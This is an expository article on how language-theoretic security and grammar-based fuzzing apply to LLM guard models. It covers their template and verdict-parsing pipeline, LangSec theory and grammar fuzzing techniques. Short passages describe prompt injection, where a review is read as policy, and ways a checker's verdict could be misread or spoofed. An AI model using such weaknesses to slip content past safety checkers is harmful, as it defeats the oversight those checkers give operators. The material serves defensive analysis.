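# Grammar-Based Fuzzing and Language-Theoretic Security for Structured LLM Safety Checkers

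## What is a structured LLM safety checker, and where does it parse anything?

A structured LLM safety checker is a large language model (LLM) that judges a piece of text, or an action that another program is about to take, against a set of rules. Such systems are commonly called "guard models" or "guardrails". The checker receives each item in a fixed template and answers in a fixed format so that another program can act on the answer. Chatbot operators run it on users' messages, the main model's replies, or both. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on one of these models, a verdict on a user's prompt can trigger blocking, routing, logging, escalation or a further review. The report credits Llama Guard (Inan et al., 2023) with one of the most widely used open designs. Llama Guard treats moderation as an instruction-following task, with a list of risk categories in the prompt.

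Two older ideas from software security, both developed for ordinary programs, might apply to structured LLM safety checkers. Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, holds that attackers exploit software largely through the languages it accepts as input, and that simpler languages with strict checks are safer. Grammar-based fuzzing automatically tests a program with inputs generated from the rules of such a language. Whether these ideas carry over to a checker depends on which of its parts read a formal language. Most of them do, but the part that makes the judgement doesn't, at least not in the sense LangSec requires.

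### Strings, grammars and tokens

A string is a finite sequence of characters, such as `09:30`. A language, in the formal sense, is a set of strings. The valid times on a 24-hour clock form a language with exactly 1,440 members. Most useful languages are far too large to list, so their designers write a grammar instead, a finite set of rules that defines which strings belong. Clock times need four rules, in which the upright bar means "or":

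```
time   → hour ":" minute
hour   → ("0" | "1") digit | "2" ("0" | "1" | "2" | "3")
minute → ("0" | "1" | "2" | "3" | "4" | "5") digit
digit  → "0" | "1" | "2" | ... | "9"
```

A recognizer is a program that accepts every string in a language and rejects all others. A recognizer for clock times accepts `09:30` and rejects `25:00`. A parser recovers the structure of a string, such as hour 9 and minute 30 from `09:30`. Many parsers in daily use accept strings that a recognizer would reject. Code that splits the string at the colon and converts both halves to numbers will return hour 25 for `25:00`, so it accepts a larger language than its author intended.

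JSON is a common notation for data that programs exchange. It pairs names with values, as in `{"hour": 9, "minute": 30}`. A schema specifies what JSON a particular program expects, for instance that `hour` must be present and be a whole number from 0 to 23. The object `{"hour": "nine"}` is valid JSON but breaks that schema.

LLMs work on tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary. A token is usually a word or a piece of one, so `kettles` might become `kett` and `les`. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, and two tokenizers can split the same string very differently. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the paper on an early open model, shows a snippet of web-page code that becomes 430 tokens with the older GPT-2 tokenizer and 257 with the GPT-NeoX-20B tokenizer.

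### One review, five steps

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in two sizes that anyone can download. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the model takes a policy written by the developer and the content to classify under it, then returns a conclusion and its reasoning. A traditional classifier is not given the policy and has to infer the rule from thousands of labelled examples. One of OpenAI's suggested uses is screening out fake reviews on a review site, so this section follows a review that reads "Great kettle, boils fast" through the process.

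| Step | Carried out by | Input |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Put the review into the template | Ordinary code | A policy and a review, both free text |
| 2. Turn the template into tokens | Ordinary code (the tokenizer) | One string with structural markers |
| 3. Generate an answer | The learned model | A sequence of tokens |
| 4. Extract the verdict | Ordinary code (the verdict parser) | Whatever the model generated |
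| 5. Allow or block | Ordinary code | A value such as 0 or 1 |

The first step takes a few lines of code. Triton AI's *Safety and security*, a guide from the University of California San Diego, shows the whole pipeline in one short script. The script sends the policy as the system message, which sets the rules, and the content as the user message. Software then joins the two using a chat template, a fixed format that turns a conversation with roles into a single stream of tokens.

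For gpt-oss-safeguard, that format is called harmony. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes it, though the card covers the general-purpose models that gpt-oss-safeguard is built on. Reserved tokens, which are vocabulary entries used only to mark structure, show where each message begins and ends, and a keyword identifies its author. Each message the model writes also carries a channel, which is analysis for reasoning, commentary for calls to outside tools, or final for the answer. The tokenizer is the one OpenAI used for GPT-4o with harmony's markers added, and it has 201,088 entries.

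All of this has a definable input language, and the grammar of the frame would fit on a page. But the frame has a slot for the review, and that slot accepts any string, including strings that look like pieces of the frame. OpenAI warns on the model's download page that the checker will not work correctly in any format other than harmony. This requirement applies to the frame and does not restrict what fills the slot.

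In the third step, the token stream stops just after the opening of an assistant message, and the model continues it one token at a time. Nobody wrote a grammar for this step, and the model can't reject its input the way a recognizer does, because it produces a next token for every sequence it receives. It relies on training instead. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the company collected examples in which messages with different roles conflict, and trained the model to follow the system message over the developer's, and the developer's over the user's.

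In one test, the system message forbids the phrase "access granted" unless a secret condition holds, and a user message tries to get the model to say it anyway. The larger model scored 0.728 out of 1 and the smaller 0.512. Each scored somewhat below the general-purpose model OpenAI made it from, and OpenAI doesn't know why. These were chat tests, a use OpenAI advises against, so they don't measure how often a review could override a policy. They do show that the model only tends to follow the boundary between roles, which the template code strictly enforces.

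The fourth step usually contains two parsers. The first splits the generated stream into channels, so that the reasoning doesn't end up in the answer. *Module harmony*, the documentation of one program for running such models, describes a parser that does this as the tokens arrive. The second parser reads the text of the final channel.

In Triton AI's script, which screens for requests for passwords and keys, the policy permits just two answers:

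```
{"violation": 0, "policy_category": null}
{"violation": 1, "policy_category": "secrets"}
```

Ignoring spacing and the order of the fields, that is a language with two members. The script has no recognizer for it. It passes the answer to Python's general JSON reader, tests whether `violation` equals 1, and prints "Allowed" in every other case. If the model wrote the 1 in quotation marks, Python would compare text with a number, find them unequal, and let the request through. Triton AI's guide tells developers to check the answer against the schema and to decide in advance what happens when it is invalid or missing, but the sample code leaves those steps out.

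Mozilla.ai's library any-guardrail wraps the same model in a different verdict language. Its documentation page, *gpt-oss-safeguard*, describes an extra instruction at the end of the policy for the model to finish its reply with VIOLATION or SAFE. If the library finds neither word, it fails closed and blocks the content. Because two published wrappers around one model accept different languages and handle unexpected output differently, a developer can't learn how the finished checker behaves from the model card alone.

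The fifth step is a single branch in the program, and OpenAI leaves it entirely to the developer.

### Three ways to get it wrong

When a checker fails, people outside it usually see only that a fake review has appeared on the site or an honest one has vanished. The failure may have any of three quite different causes inside the checker.

**The structure of the input is misread.** A review might quote the shop's own rules under a heading, and the model might take the quotation for part of its policy. Or the template code might cut a long review short. In both cases the model judges something other than the review customers will see, and it may still return a well-formed verdict. Prompt injection, in which a model obeys text in untrusted data as if it were an instruction, belongs here too, because the model can mistake data for rules even when every marker is in the right place.

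**The model misjudges the content.** It received the right text and the right policy but reached the wrong verdict. This is common. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard with several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model matched the reference label for every policy. OpenAI reports that the larger model got 46.3% of items right, the smaller one 43.6%, and the much bigger GPT-5 Thinking 43.2%.

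Those figures look worse than they are. A checker that was right 92.6% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would also score about 46%, though OpenAI doesn't give the actual number of policies. On a public moderation dataset from 2022, both model sizes reached an F1 score of 82.9%, a measure that balances missed violations against false alarms. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better.

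Newer tests support the same conclusion. *SafePyramid* (2026) gave written policies to 10 frontier LLMs and 5 guard models and found them far from reliable, especially where one rule depends on another or where the policy defines a new concept. *ConsisGuard* (2026) addresses cases where a checker's written reasoning contradicts its final decision. If the reasoning identifies a violation but the label is "safe", a verdict parser that returns "safe" is working correctly, so stricter parsing would not catch the model's error.

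**The verdict is misread.** The program acts on a different verdict from the one the model wrote, as with the quotation marks above. Reading the verdict involves no judgement, so this is the failure that ordinary software engineering can address most directly. It is easy to overlook because a benchmark that scores the model with its own careful parser never runs the parser a company has deployed.

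LangSec and fuzzing clearly apply to the third failure and to the half of the first that involves code. Whether they apply to the half that involves the model is debatable. Neither helps much with the second failure, in which both the input and the answer were well formed.

### Do the checkers of 2026 still work this way?

Some guard models generate their decisions as text. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a model that takes moderation instructions, a policy, the content and a required output format, and generates a structured decision. This is the same arrangement as gpt-oss-safeguard, with images added. *TRACE* (August 2026), a benchmark, surveys current guard models and describes them as returning textual labels such as "safe" or "unsafe". The five steps apply unchanged to all of these models.

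A second design became popular in the autumn. In September, the company TypeSafe AI released Jev, which accepts text but returns only numbers: a probability for a yes/no question, a distribution over fixed choices, or a rating on a scale (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). These systems are commonly called decision models. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Roy Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) gives the example of a customer who was charged twice and wants a refund. A developer could ask an LLM to write a JSON object naming the right team and the urgency, or could use a decision model to score answers fixed in advance.

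Safety teams took this up quickly, mainly for speed. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) report in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* that PolicyLM scores content in several categories in one pass, fast enough for live chat. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) presents a checker that answers many policy questions without generating any output tokens. LLaDA-Guard, presented in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), instead produces a score by comparing how well each possible label explains the text under review.

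Shieldstral, a small checker that Mistral AI released in August, shows the arithmetic. The model takes in a yes/no question about some content, such as whether it promotes violence. Of all the tokens that could come next, the software looks at only two and takes the model's raw scores for them, *z*(yes) and *z*(no). *Shieldstral* (2026) defines the safety score as

*s* = exp(*z*(yes)) / (exp(*z*(yes)) + exp(*z*(no)))

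and flags the content at a threshold of 0.5, which amounts to asking which of the two raw scores is higher. There is no text to parse, so the verdict parser shrinks to a comparison of two numbers. A misread verdict becomes much less likely, though a developer can still set a bad threshold or mix up what "yes" stands for.

The other failures are still possible. *Build your own decision model* (Tahir, 2026) points out that fixed options rule out an answer outside the list but do not guarantee a correct one. The formula can also hide a malfunction. Suppose something in the input disrupts the model's output, so that it gives "yes" a probability of 0.002, "no" a probability of 0.001, and nearly everything else to unrelated words. A checker that writes out its answer would probably produce something odd, which a strict parser could catch. The formula instead gives *s* = 0.67, which looks like an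 ordinary, moderately confident verdict.

The input side has hardly changed. Shieldstral's prompt is a fixed system message followed by three tagged fields, the instruction, the question and the document, and the document field is as open as the slot in harmony. Its developers also deliberately trained the model to tolerate varied formats. When the document contains both a user's prompt and a model's reply, the training data joins them in a format drawn at random from seven families, including bracketed labels, XML-style tags and bold Markdown labels. In the seventh, nothing marks where the prompt ends and the reply begins. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, this variety is meant to help the model generalize across phrasings, which is sensible for a classifier that will meet many customers' formats. A recognizer built on LangSec's principles would instead accept one of the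 seven formats and reject the rest.

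## Why does LangSec hold that complex input languages breed exploits?

LangSec began with a complaint about database security. In 2005 Robert Hansen and Meredith Patterson, computer scientists at the University of Iowa, searched six commonly available programming books for advice on checking input. Three had none, and a fourth mentioned the subject only in passing. The other two recommended regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, and one of them warned that a check that rejects 1% of good data is "far more annoying" than one that lets through 10% of bad data.

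Hansen and Patterson (2005) argued in *Guns and Butter* that programmers don't have to trade safety against convenience. They thought programmers were making both kinds of error because they were using the wrong tool.

Their test case was SQL injection. Programs use SQL to send commands to a database. A website might check a login by pasting the visitor's name and password into an SQL command that looks up the matching account. If the password contains a quotation mark, the database treats that mark as the end of the password and the rest as part of the command. A visitor can use this to add a condition that is always true and log in as someone else.

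The resulting command is valid SQL, so an ordinary SQL parser accepts it. Filtering with a regular expression isn't reliable either, because SQL has nested structure and regular expressions can't track nesting. For example, suppose a regular expression has to match strings of opening parentheses followed by the same number of closing ones, such as `((()))`. A regular expression corresponds to a machine with a fixed number of states. Once a string has more opening parentheses than the machine has states, two different counts must leave the machine in the same state, and it then handles whatever follows identically. Any regular expression that accepts all the balanced strings therefore accepts some unbalanced ones too.

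Hansen and Patterson proposed a much smaller language that contains only the login command, with two slots for plain text. The website inserts what the visitor typed into the command, then parses the whole command against this smaller language. An injected condition changes the command's structure, so the parser rejects it. Checking the password alone would not be enough, because the same characters can be harmless in one place and a command in another.

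Patterson and Len Sassaman, a doctoral student in Leuven who had helped build anonymity software, then extended the idea from databases to any program that reads untrusted input. Sassaman died in July 2011, aged 31. The main statements of the theory came out at the end of that year, with Sergey Bratus and Anna Shubina of Dartmouth College among the co-authors.

### The argument

Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, make a strong claim: if nobody can parse a system's valid inputs simply, nobody can make the system secure in practice. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, a technical report, supply the formal version. The case rests on three premises:

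1. Every program that takes input contains a parser, whether or not anyone set out to write one.
2. The more powerful the input language, the harder it is to verify that parser.
3. Checks scattered through a program leave room for states that nobody intended, and input can drive the program into them.

Bratus, Hermerschmidt and colleagues point out in *Curing the Vulnerable Parser* that any statement that touches input may be doing some parsing. For example, the line in Triton AI's script that tests whether `violation` equals 1 does part of a recognizer's job.

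The call for papers for the LangSec (2026) workshop goes further and describes all software that processes input as an interpreter and the inputs as its programs. Even a photograph or a kettle review is a program in this sense, because it determines which instructions the computer carries out next.

Some input languages are small enough to test exhaustively. Only 10,000 strings consist of two digits, a colon and two more digits, so a tester can try a clock-time parser on every one. Nested data has no such limit on the number of possible inputs. Some inputs even contain whole programs, such as PDF documents that carry JavaScript. In their 2026 survey *Seventy Years of Parsing*, Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith note that checking the grammar of that code is manageable, but checking that it will run without error is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every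 case. The best-known undecidable question is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop.

The 2011 papers sometimes blur these two kinds of checking. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman and colleagues write that SQL became Turing-complete when it gained recursive queries, meaning that it could express any computation, and that recognizing such a language is undecidable. Yet in their own technical report, they observe that PostgreSQL, SQLite and MySQL all parse SQL with grammars from a well-behaved class, so it is still easy to decide whether a string is grammatical SQL. No algorithm can decide in general what a recursive query will do when it runs. The argument is therefore much stronger when "valid input" means input that behaves acceptably than when it means input that fits the grammar.

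LangSec's best-known idea, as *Stopping 0-Days with Formal Languages* describes it, is that the code that validates input ends up spread throughout the program and doesn't match what the programmers assume about the data. Suppose one function reads a length from a message. Hundreds of lines later, another function copies that many bytes into a fixed-size space in memory, because its author assumed somebody had already checked the length. If nobody had, a long message overwrites whatever lies next to that space, which may include the address where the processor will continue once the function ends.

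An attacker who controls that address can make the processor run a series of code fragments already in the program, each of which performs one small operation. Together the fragments work like the instruction set of a second computer that nobody designed. Security researchers call this a weird machine, and the attacker's message is its program. A weird machine doesn't have to involve memory errors, since Sassaman and colleagues also count ordinary features that an attacker uses for an unintended purpose.

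The last two premises are more loosely connected than the papers suggest. A complex language makes coding mistakes more likely and harder to rule out, but the mistakes are in the code. A careless programmer can overrun memory while reading even a very simple format, and automatically generated parsers let careful programmers read nested data safely.

### When can anyone prove that two parsers agree?

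Verification is even harder when two programs read the same message, because each may interpret it reasonably and still disagree with the other. Website certificates are the standard example. The authority that signs a certificate and the browser that relies on it must both read the name it contains. If that name includes a character with the value zero, some programs treat the character as ordinary text and others as the end of the name. The technical report describes how an attacker could use this difference to obtain a certificate for a site they owned and have a browser accept it as a bank's or a payment company's.

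Whether a developer can prove in advance that two parsers will never disagree depends on the class of language they parse. The linguist Noam Chomsky sorted grammars into classes by their power in the 1950s, and computer scientists later matched each class to the weakest kind of machine that can recognize its languages.

| Class of language | What a recognizer needs | Example | Can an algorithm always tell whether two grammars define the same language? |
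|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed number of states | Clock times, web addresses | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | States plus a stack, with one possible move at each step | JSON | Yes |
| Context-free in general | States plus a stack, and the ability to guess | Palindromes | No |
| Context-sensitive | Memory in proportion to the input | PNG images | No |
| Recursively enumerable | Unlimited memory | PDF, if valid scripts must run without error | No |

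A stack is memory that gives access only to the most recently added item, like a pile of plates. It suits nesting because the last bracket opened must be the first one closed.

For regular languages, a simple search can prove that two machines accept the same strings. It runs both machines side by side on the same inputs and records each pair of states they reach. If the machines have *m* and *n* states, there are at most *m* × *n* pairs to visit. The search either reaches a pair in which one machine accepts and the other rejects, or runs out of pairs, which proves that the languages are equal. For example, a strict machine might accept only valid clock times, while a lax one accepts any two digits, a colon and any two digits. After a first `2`, the strict machine can continue only on the digits 0 to 3, while the lax one can continue on any digit. A `5` therefore sends the strict machine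 to permanent rejection, but the lax machine goes on to accept `25:00`, so the search finds a difference. The two machines disagree on 8,560 strings in total.

Because a stack can grow without limit, that search may never end. For decades, no one knew whether another method existed for deterministic context-free languages, until Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997 that one does.

No such method exists for context-free languages in general, and the textbook proof relies on the halting problem. The proof takes any computer program and considers step-by-step written records of its runs, up to the point where it stops. A context-free grammar can generate exactly the strings that are *not* correct records, because its recognizer can guess where a record contains an error and use its stack to confirm it. If the program never stops, no correct record exists, and the grammar generates every string.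 So an algorithm that could compare this grammar with the trivial grammar for "all strings" would reveal whether the program stops, which no algorithm can do for every program.

The deterministic class is narrower than the class of unambiguous grammars, which give each string only one structure, though Sassaman and colleagues equate the two. Palindromes, for example, have an unambiguous grammar, but a deterministic pushdown automaton can't detect when it has reached the middle of one. A designer who has removed every ambiguity from a format therefore still can't count on an algorithm to compare two grammars for it.

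A defender who puts a filter in front of a program mostly wants to know whether the program safely handles every input the filter accepts, rather than whether the two sets of inputs are equal. This property is called containment, and the technical report notes that it is undecidable even for deterministic context-free languages.

Lucas and colleagues' survey describes a way to check whether one language is contained in another for many practical formats. It uses visibly pushdown languages, a class that researchers proposed in 2004. In these languages, each symbol's effect on the stack is fixed in advance, so an opening bracket always adds an item and a closing bracket always removes one. The survey places JSON in this class. If each symbol has the same stack effect in two such languages, A and B, then the set of strings in A but not in B is also a visibly pushdown language, and an algorithm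 can check whether it is empty. If it is, A is contained in B.

The survey also notes that structural equivalence is decidable for context-free grammars, although plain equality isn't. Structural equivalence means that two parsers recover the same structure from a message, not just that they accept the same messages, and security usually requires it.

Undecidability means that no single method can check equivalence for every pair of grammars, but it doesn't stop people from proving that a particular pair agrees. Sassaman and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from it that nobody can check equivalence in practice for complex protocols. The bigger obstacle is that many parsers are handwritten code with no grammar, and comparing two arbitrary programs is undecidable however simple the format they read.

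### What should a designer do?

Sassaman and colleagues first advise designers to choose the least powerful language that will do the job. They want extra power in an input format treated like extra permissions for a user, granted reluctantly and only after a risk assessment. If messages don't need nested data, the format shouldn't allow nesting. Where nesting is necessary, they regard JSON as about the right choice. By this standard, even JSON is more powerful than Triton AI's checker needs for its two possible verdicts.

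The program should also recognize the whole input before it acts on any part of it. According to *The Bugs We Have to Kill* (2015), the parser should ensure that the conditions the rest of the program depends on are already true. Later code then doesn't need the scattered validation that contributes to weird machines.

Finally, both ends of a connection should use the same recognizer, ideally one generated from a single grammar. Patterson's tool Dejector does this for SQL. It takes a set of known good commands and the database's own grammar, deletes every rule that the good commands don't use, and generates a parser from what remains. The technical report criticizes later tools that used a generic SQL grammar instead, or approximated SQL with a regular language. One such tool's developers had said that troublesome nested structures didn't come up in practice, but Sassaman and colleagues found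 four in PostgreSQL's grammar. Dejector's exactness, however, ties it to one version of the database's parser.

Designers have started to apply the same advice to software agents. At the 2026 LangSec workshop, Hugo O'Connor presented CBCL, a language for messages between agents that keeps every message within the deterministic context-free class.

This contradicts one of the internet's founding maxims. Jon Postel, who edited many of the internet's early standards, advised programmers to "be liberal in what you accept from others". Sassaman and colleagues grant that tolerance helped different systems work together, but they object that each program is tolerant in its own way, so different recipients can interpret the same malformed message differently.

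### Does the theory hold up?

Nobody has a good measure of the complexity that is supposed to cause exploits. The Chomsky hierarchy is the obvious candidate, but it fits real formats badly. Many formats contain a length field, a number that specifies how many bytes follow. No context-free grammar can express this, so the hierarchy ranks PNG above JSON, although reading a number and then that many bytes takes only a few lines of code. Most length fields also have a maximum value, which makes the set of valid files finite and would put the same format in the hierarchy's lowest class. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy does not accurately capture the formats people have designed.

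The evidence that complexity leads to exploits is mostly individual cases. For example, *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* (Ali, Anantharaman et al., 2021) reviews several input-handling exploits and sorts them by root cause. Such collections show that the mechanism is real, but they can't establish that programs with simpler input languages suffer fewer exploits, because they leave out programs that nobody exploited.

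LangSec's defenders can reasonably reply that complexity limits what people manage to prove. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) presents a program that decides whether to allow requests, with a proof that the deployed code agrees with its mathematical definition for every policy, request and session state. The project deliberately kept its policy language small, because richer features, such as wildcards in file paths, would have either broken the parsing tool's model or made the automated proofs intractable. Another experiment used Crema, a programming language deliberately made weaker than a general-purpose one. An analysis tool covered more of a mail-protocol parser written in Crema than of the one in the mail server qmail, and explored fewer program states to do it. Neither result is a count of exploits, but both support the premise that simpler languages are easier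 to verify.

Another objection is that many flaws concern what an input means and have little to do with its form. *LangSec revisited* (Poll, 2018) divides input flaws into those that arise when a program processes input and those that arise when it forwards input to another system, as in SQL injection. Poll accepts that LangSec identifies common root causes for both, but observes that much of the work has gone into eliminating parser bugs. Forwarding flaws may involve no such bug. In SQL injection, the database parses the injected command correctly, but nobody expected it to parse that command at all (Poll, 2018, *Strings Considered Harmful*).

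Hansen and Patterson answered part of this in 2005. If a dangerous meaning always comes with a distinctive structure, a designer can define a sublanguage that lacks the structure and so cannot express the meaning. But they left the analysis of meaning largely out of scope, warned that a programmer can easily define a bad sublanguage, and said they had no "silver bullet". The 2026 access-control proof is similarly limited because it doesn't verify that the policy is sensible. And some distinctions don't appear in structure at all. A fake review of a kettle can match an honest one word for word, so no grammar can separate them.

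The most practical complaint is that validation takes time. Brady and Smith, in *Parsing, Performance, and Pareto in Data Stream Security*, acknowledge that filtering network traffic this way can slow a system considerably. They responded by concentrating the checking on high-risk regions, which leaves weaker protection elsewhere.

At the 2026 workshop, the same two researchers responded with a technique that avoids this compromise. PAPI (provenance-aware parse insertion) analyses a program's source code to work out where it needs parsers. For example, one function might receive and parse a review, then pass it unchanged to a second function that looks up the author's account, while a third function shortens the review for display. Validating the text on entry to every function would take three parses. PAPI first records which inputs each function modifies, then follows the data between functions.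 The second function needs no further parse because it receives exactly what the first one validated, but the shortened text is a new value and needs its own parse.

Brady and Smith evaluated the tool on two open-source programs. PAPI removes repeated work, but it doesn't reduce the work of the first parse. Its central assumption also may not hold, because a string that is valid as a customer's name may not be valid as a file name. Skipping the second check is safe only if both functions require input in the same language.

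### From parsers to language models

*AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (von Hippel and Miyazono, 2025) applies the LangSec argument to LLMs. It describes three ways to manage the risks of AI systems: give the system the right goals, have people review its output, or specify properties of the output and check them by machine. Von Hippel and Miyazono doubt that the first two will keep pace with AI, so they focus on the third.

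Two features of LLM applications lend themselves to machine checking. With structured output, the model has to answer in a fixed format such as JSON. With tool use, the model writes a command that ordinary software carries out. Von Hippel and Miyazono asked Maitai, a company that hosts and routes LLMs for other businesses, how common these features are. In its data, about 21.2% of requests used structured outputs and 32.7% used tool calls, with minimal overlap, so a little over half of all requests used one or the other. The data covers one vendor's customers in 2025, and businesses that pay for such a service may well use both features more than most.

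Developers extend their parsers for structured outputs bit by bit as users ask for features, and run them without isolating them from the main application. An attacker who can influence what a model writes could get it to produce a malformed object that exploits a bug in the parser. This attack takes one more step than usual, but it targets the same sort of parser that LangSec researchers have studied since 2005.

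Von Hippel and Miyazono identify one difference between parsing LLM output and classical recognition. A classical recognizer simply rejects invalid input, but they want the parser to return a clear error message so that the application can ask the model to repair its answer. Retrying is more convenient, but it also gives an attacker several chances to get something past the parser.

With tool use, the natural LangSec question is which commands the model may issue. They cite attacks in which text in a prompt leads a model to write harmful SQL, and they blame applications that run whatever the model produces without first confining it to a safe sublanguage. One of their sample policies is that a database tool never deletes anything. A sublanguage of SQL with no deletion commands would largely enforce this, and it is almost the same remedy that Hansen and Patterson proposed. Another sample policy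 limits a weather tool to 100 queries per second. No grammar for a single command can enforce that limit, because each query is harmless and only the rate is a problem.

To learn about attitudes in industry, von Hippel and Miyazono surveyed five founders of AI start-ups through the private network of Y Combinator, the investment firm that had backed them. Four used structured outputs, one had written a custom parser, and four expressed concerns about security. None let AI change live systems on its own. The researchers rightly call the results anecdotal. Even in a random sample of five, a count of four would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 28% to over 99%, and this sample was not random, since all five founders came from a single investor's network, to which von Hippel also belongs.

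The paper reports no experiments on LLMs. It is a call to action, with three directions for research:

- **Type contracts** would state exactly what an output must look like and enforce it. At present a program that expects a name and an age may receive an object with one of them undefined, and carry on regardless. Von Hippel and Miyazono want contracts that can include arbitrary logical conditions. They also want to extend methods that keep a model within a grammar while it writes.
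- **Formal verification** would have AI systems prove that their own output is safe or correct. In 2025 they considered it an open question whether AI could consistently prove nontrivial theorems about software.
- **Sandboxing** is for cases where enforcing a policy is too hard. The tool runs in isolation, for instance on a temporary copy of the database, so that a bad command does little damage.

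The second of these has moved fastest. At the 2026 LangSec workshop, Julien Vanegue of Bloomberg described LLMs as ubiquitous in generating proofs about programs and said that writing specifications is the new bottleneck. The developer of a safety checker can specify the form of a verdict in a line or two, but specifying "harmful" or "fake" would require settling the question that the checker exists to judge.

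Von Hippel and Miyazono knew of only one earlier academic study of LLMs from a LangSec perspective. That study produced TEAIS, a testing framework that used fuzzing but did not cover structured outputs or tool use. The two researchers called fuzzing LLMs until the models violate their own output contracts "a low-hanging fruit".

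## How does grammar-based fuzzing generate tests and recognise a failure?

The name "fuzzing" dates from 1990, when Miller and colleagues fed random characters to standard UNIX programs and watched for crashes and hangs. Generating tests from a grammar is an older idea. *High-Performance Generation of Constrained Inputs* (Crump, Turcotte and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 1967 paper by Burkhardt.

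A fuzzer needs a generator, which produces the inputs, and an oracle, which is the rule for deciding whether the program has failed. The fuzzers described here test compilers, databases, file readers and chip designs, not LLM checkers.

### Why random text rarely gets past a parser

Suppose a program accepts only web addresses that start with `http://`. *Mutation-Based Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, calculates that seven characters picked at random from a set of 96 have a 1 in 96⁷ chance of spelling `http://`, or about 1 in 75 trillion. At a million attempts per second, the first success would take more than two years on average, and the rest of the address could still be invalid.

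*Directed Grammar-Based Test Generation* (Kirschner and Soremekun, 2025) gives a small example with a Java function that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers from input such as `euclid(36,20)`. Random strings ran none of the function's code (0% coverage). Strings generated from a grammar, with random numbers in the right places, ran 64% of it.

Random text tests the code that rejects bad input, which LangSec considers very important, but it doesn't test any of the code that runs after input is accepted.

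### Growing a string from a grammar

Take an invented verdict record with one of two labels and a list of up to two codes:

```
record → label "[" codes "]"
label  → "safe" | "unsafe"
codes  → "" | code | code "," code
code   → "A" | "B" | "C"
```

A recognizer uses these rules to check a string. A generator uses the same rules to build one. It begins with the start symbol, `record`, and keeps replacing symbols with the right-hand sides of their rules until only literal text is left. Where a rule offers alternatives, it picks one at random:

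```
record
label[codes]
unsafe[codes]
unsafe[code,code]
unsafe[A,code]
unsafe[A,C]
```

There is one empty list, three lists with one code and nine with two, so the grammar defines 2 × (1 + 3 + 9) = 26 strings. A tester can run all of them. Random choices would sample them unevenly, producing `safe[]` once in 6 attempts on average but `unsafe[A,C]` only once in 54.

Most grammars allow repetition without limit. Two new rules do that for the list of codes:

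```
codes → "" | code more
more  → "" | "," code more
```

The language is now infinite. If the generator has a one-half chance of adding each further code, including the first, it produces a list of exactly *k* codes with probability 1/2^(*k*+1). The mean length is

0 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/8 + 3 × 1/16 + … = 1

Most tests are tiny, even though the language sets no limit on string length. A bug that needs at least 20 codes would turn up about once in a million records. Raising the chance of adding another code to 90% increases the mean to 9 codes, and about 12% of lists then have at least 20.

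Nesting is more troublesome, because one symbol can turn into several. For example, if a generator uses the rule `value → "0" | "[" value "," value "]"` and picks the second alternative two-thirds of the time, half of all attempts run forever. The probability *q* that an attempt finishes satisfies *q* = 1/3 + (2/3)*q*², because the generator either stops at once or has to finish both inner values. The solution that applies is *q* = 1/2.

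Capping the number of unexpanded symbols does not guarantee that generation ends. The Fuzzing Book's *Efficient Grammar Fuzzing* shows a simple generator hanging on a grammar for arithmetic. When it reaches the cap, the only expansion it can still apply to one of the symbols puts an expression in parentheses, so it adds parentheses forever.

The chapter solves this by giving every expansion a numeric cost, a method it credits to a 2000 paper by Luke. An expansion's cost is 1 plus the costs of the symbols in it, and a symbol's cost is that of its lowest-cost expansion. An expansion that leads back to the same symbol has infinite cost. In the arithmetic grammar, a digit has a cost of 1 and a whole expression has a cost of 5. In the record grammar, the empty expansion of `more` has a cost of 1, and the expansion that adds another code has infinite cost.

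The generator then works in three phases:

1. It picks the most expensive expansions until it has a minimum number of open symbols.
2. It picks expansions at random until it reaches a maximum.
3. It picks the cheapest expansions until no open symbols remain.

The last phase always ends, because each step reduces the minimum number of expansions still needed by 1. Beyond a depth of three, Kirschner and Soremekun's random grammar fuzzer simply chooses the alternative that leads to the shortest possible subtree.

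The generator stores its work in progress as a derivation tree, which records the expansion that produced each piece of text. This is faster than searching a growing string for the next symbol to replace. The fastest tools also compile each grammar rule into its own function. According to Crump and colleagues, such tools produce millions of syntactically valid inputs per second.

### Steering the generator

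Many fuzzers start from real inputs and change them a little. Changing characters blindly tends to break the format. For example, turning the comma in `unsafe[A,C]` into a semicolon makes the record invalid. A grammar-based fuzzer can instead parse the record and replace one part of its parse tree with another of the same kind. Replacing the second `code`, for instance, might give `unsafe[A,B]`. The fuzzer can also swap matching parts between two records, a technique called crossover. LangFuzz, by Holler and Zeller, recombines fragments of existing JavaScript programs in this way and has found more than 2,600 bugs in the major web browsers.

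A fuzzer can use coverage, meaning which parts of the code an input runs, to choose which inputs to change. *SoK* (Abarajithan, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a review of 52 fuzzers for computer hardware, explains the method using the software fuzzer AFL++ and a PDF reader. AFL++ picks a file from a small collection, alters some bytes and opens the result in the PDF reader. Light instrumentation records which jumps the program made between pieces of code, and roughly how often. If the altered file caused a new jump, or markedly changed how often a familiar one occurred, AFL++ adds the file to the collection to alter again later. Nautilus, an earlier landmark fuzzer, combined this feedback with a grammar.

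Grammar-based whitebox fuzzing, introduced in 2008, records the branch conditions that an input satisfies as the program runs. It then negates one of them and uses a constraint solver to find an input that takes the other branch and still fits the grammar.

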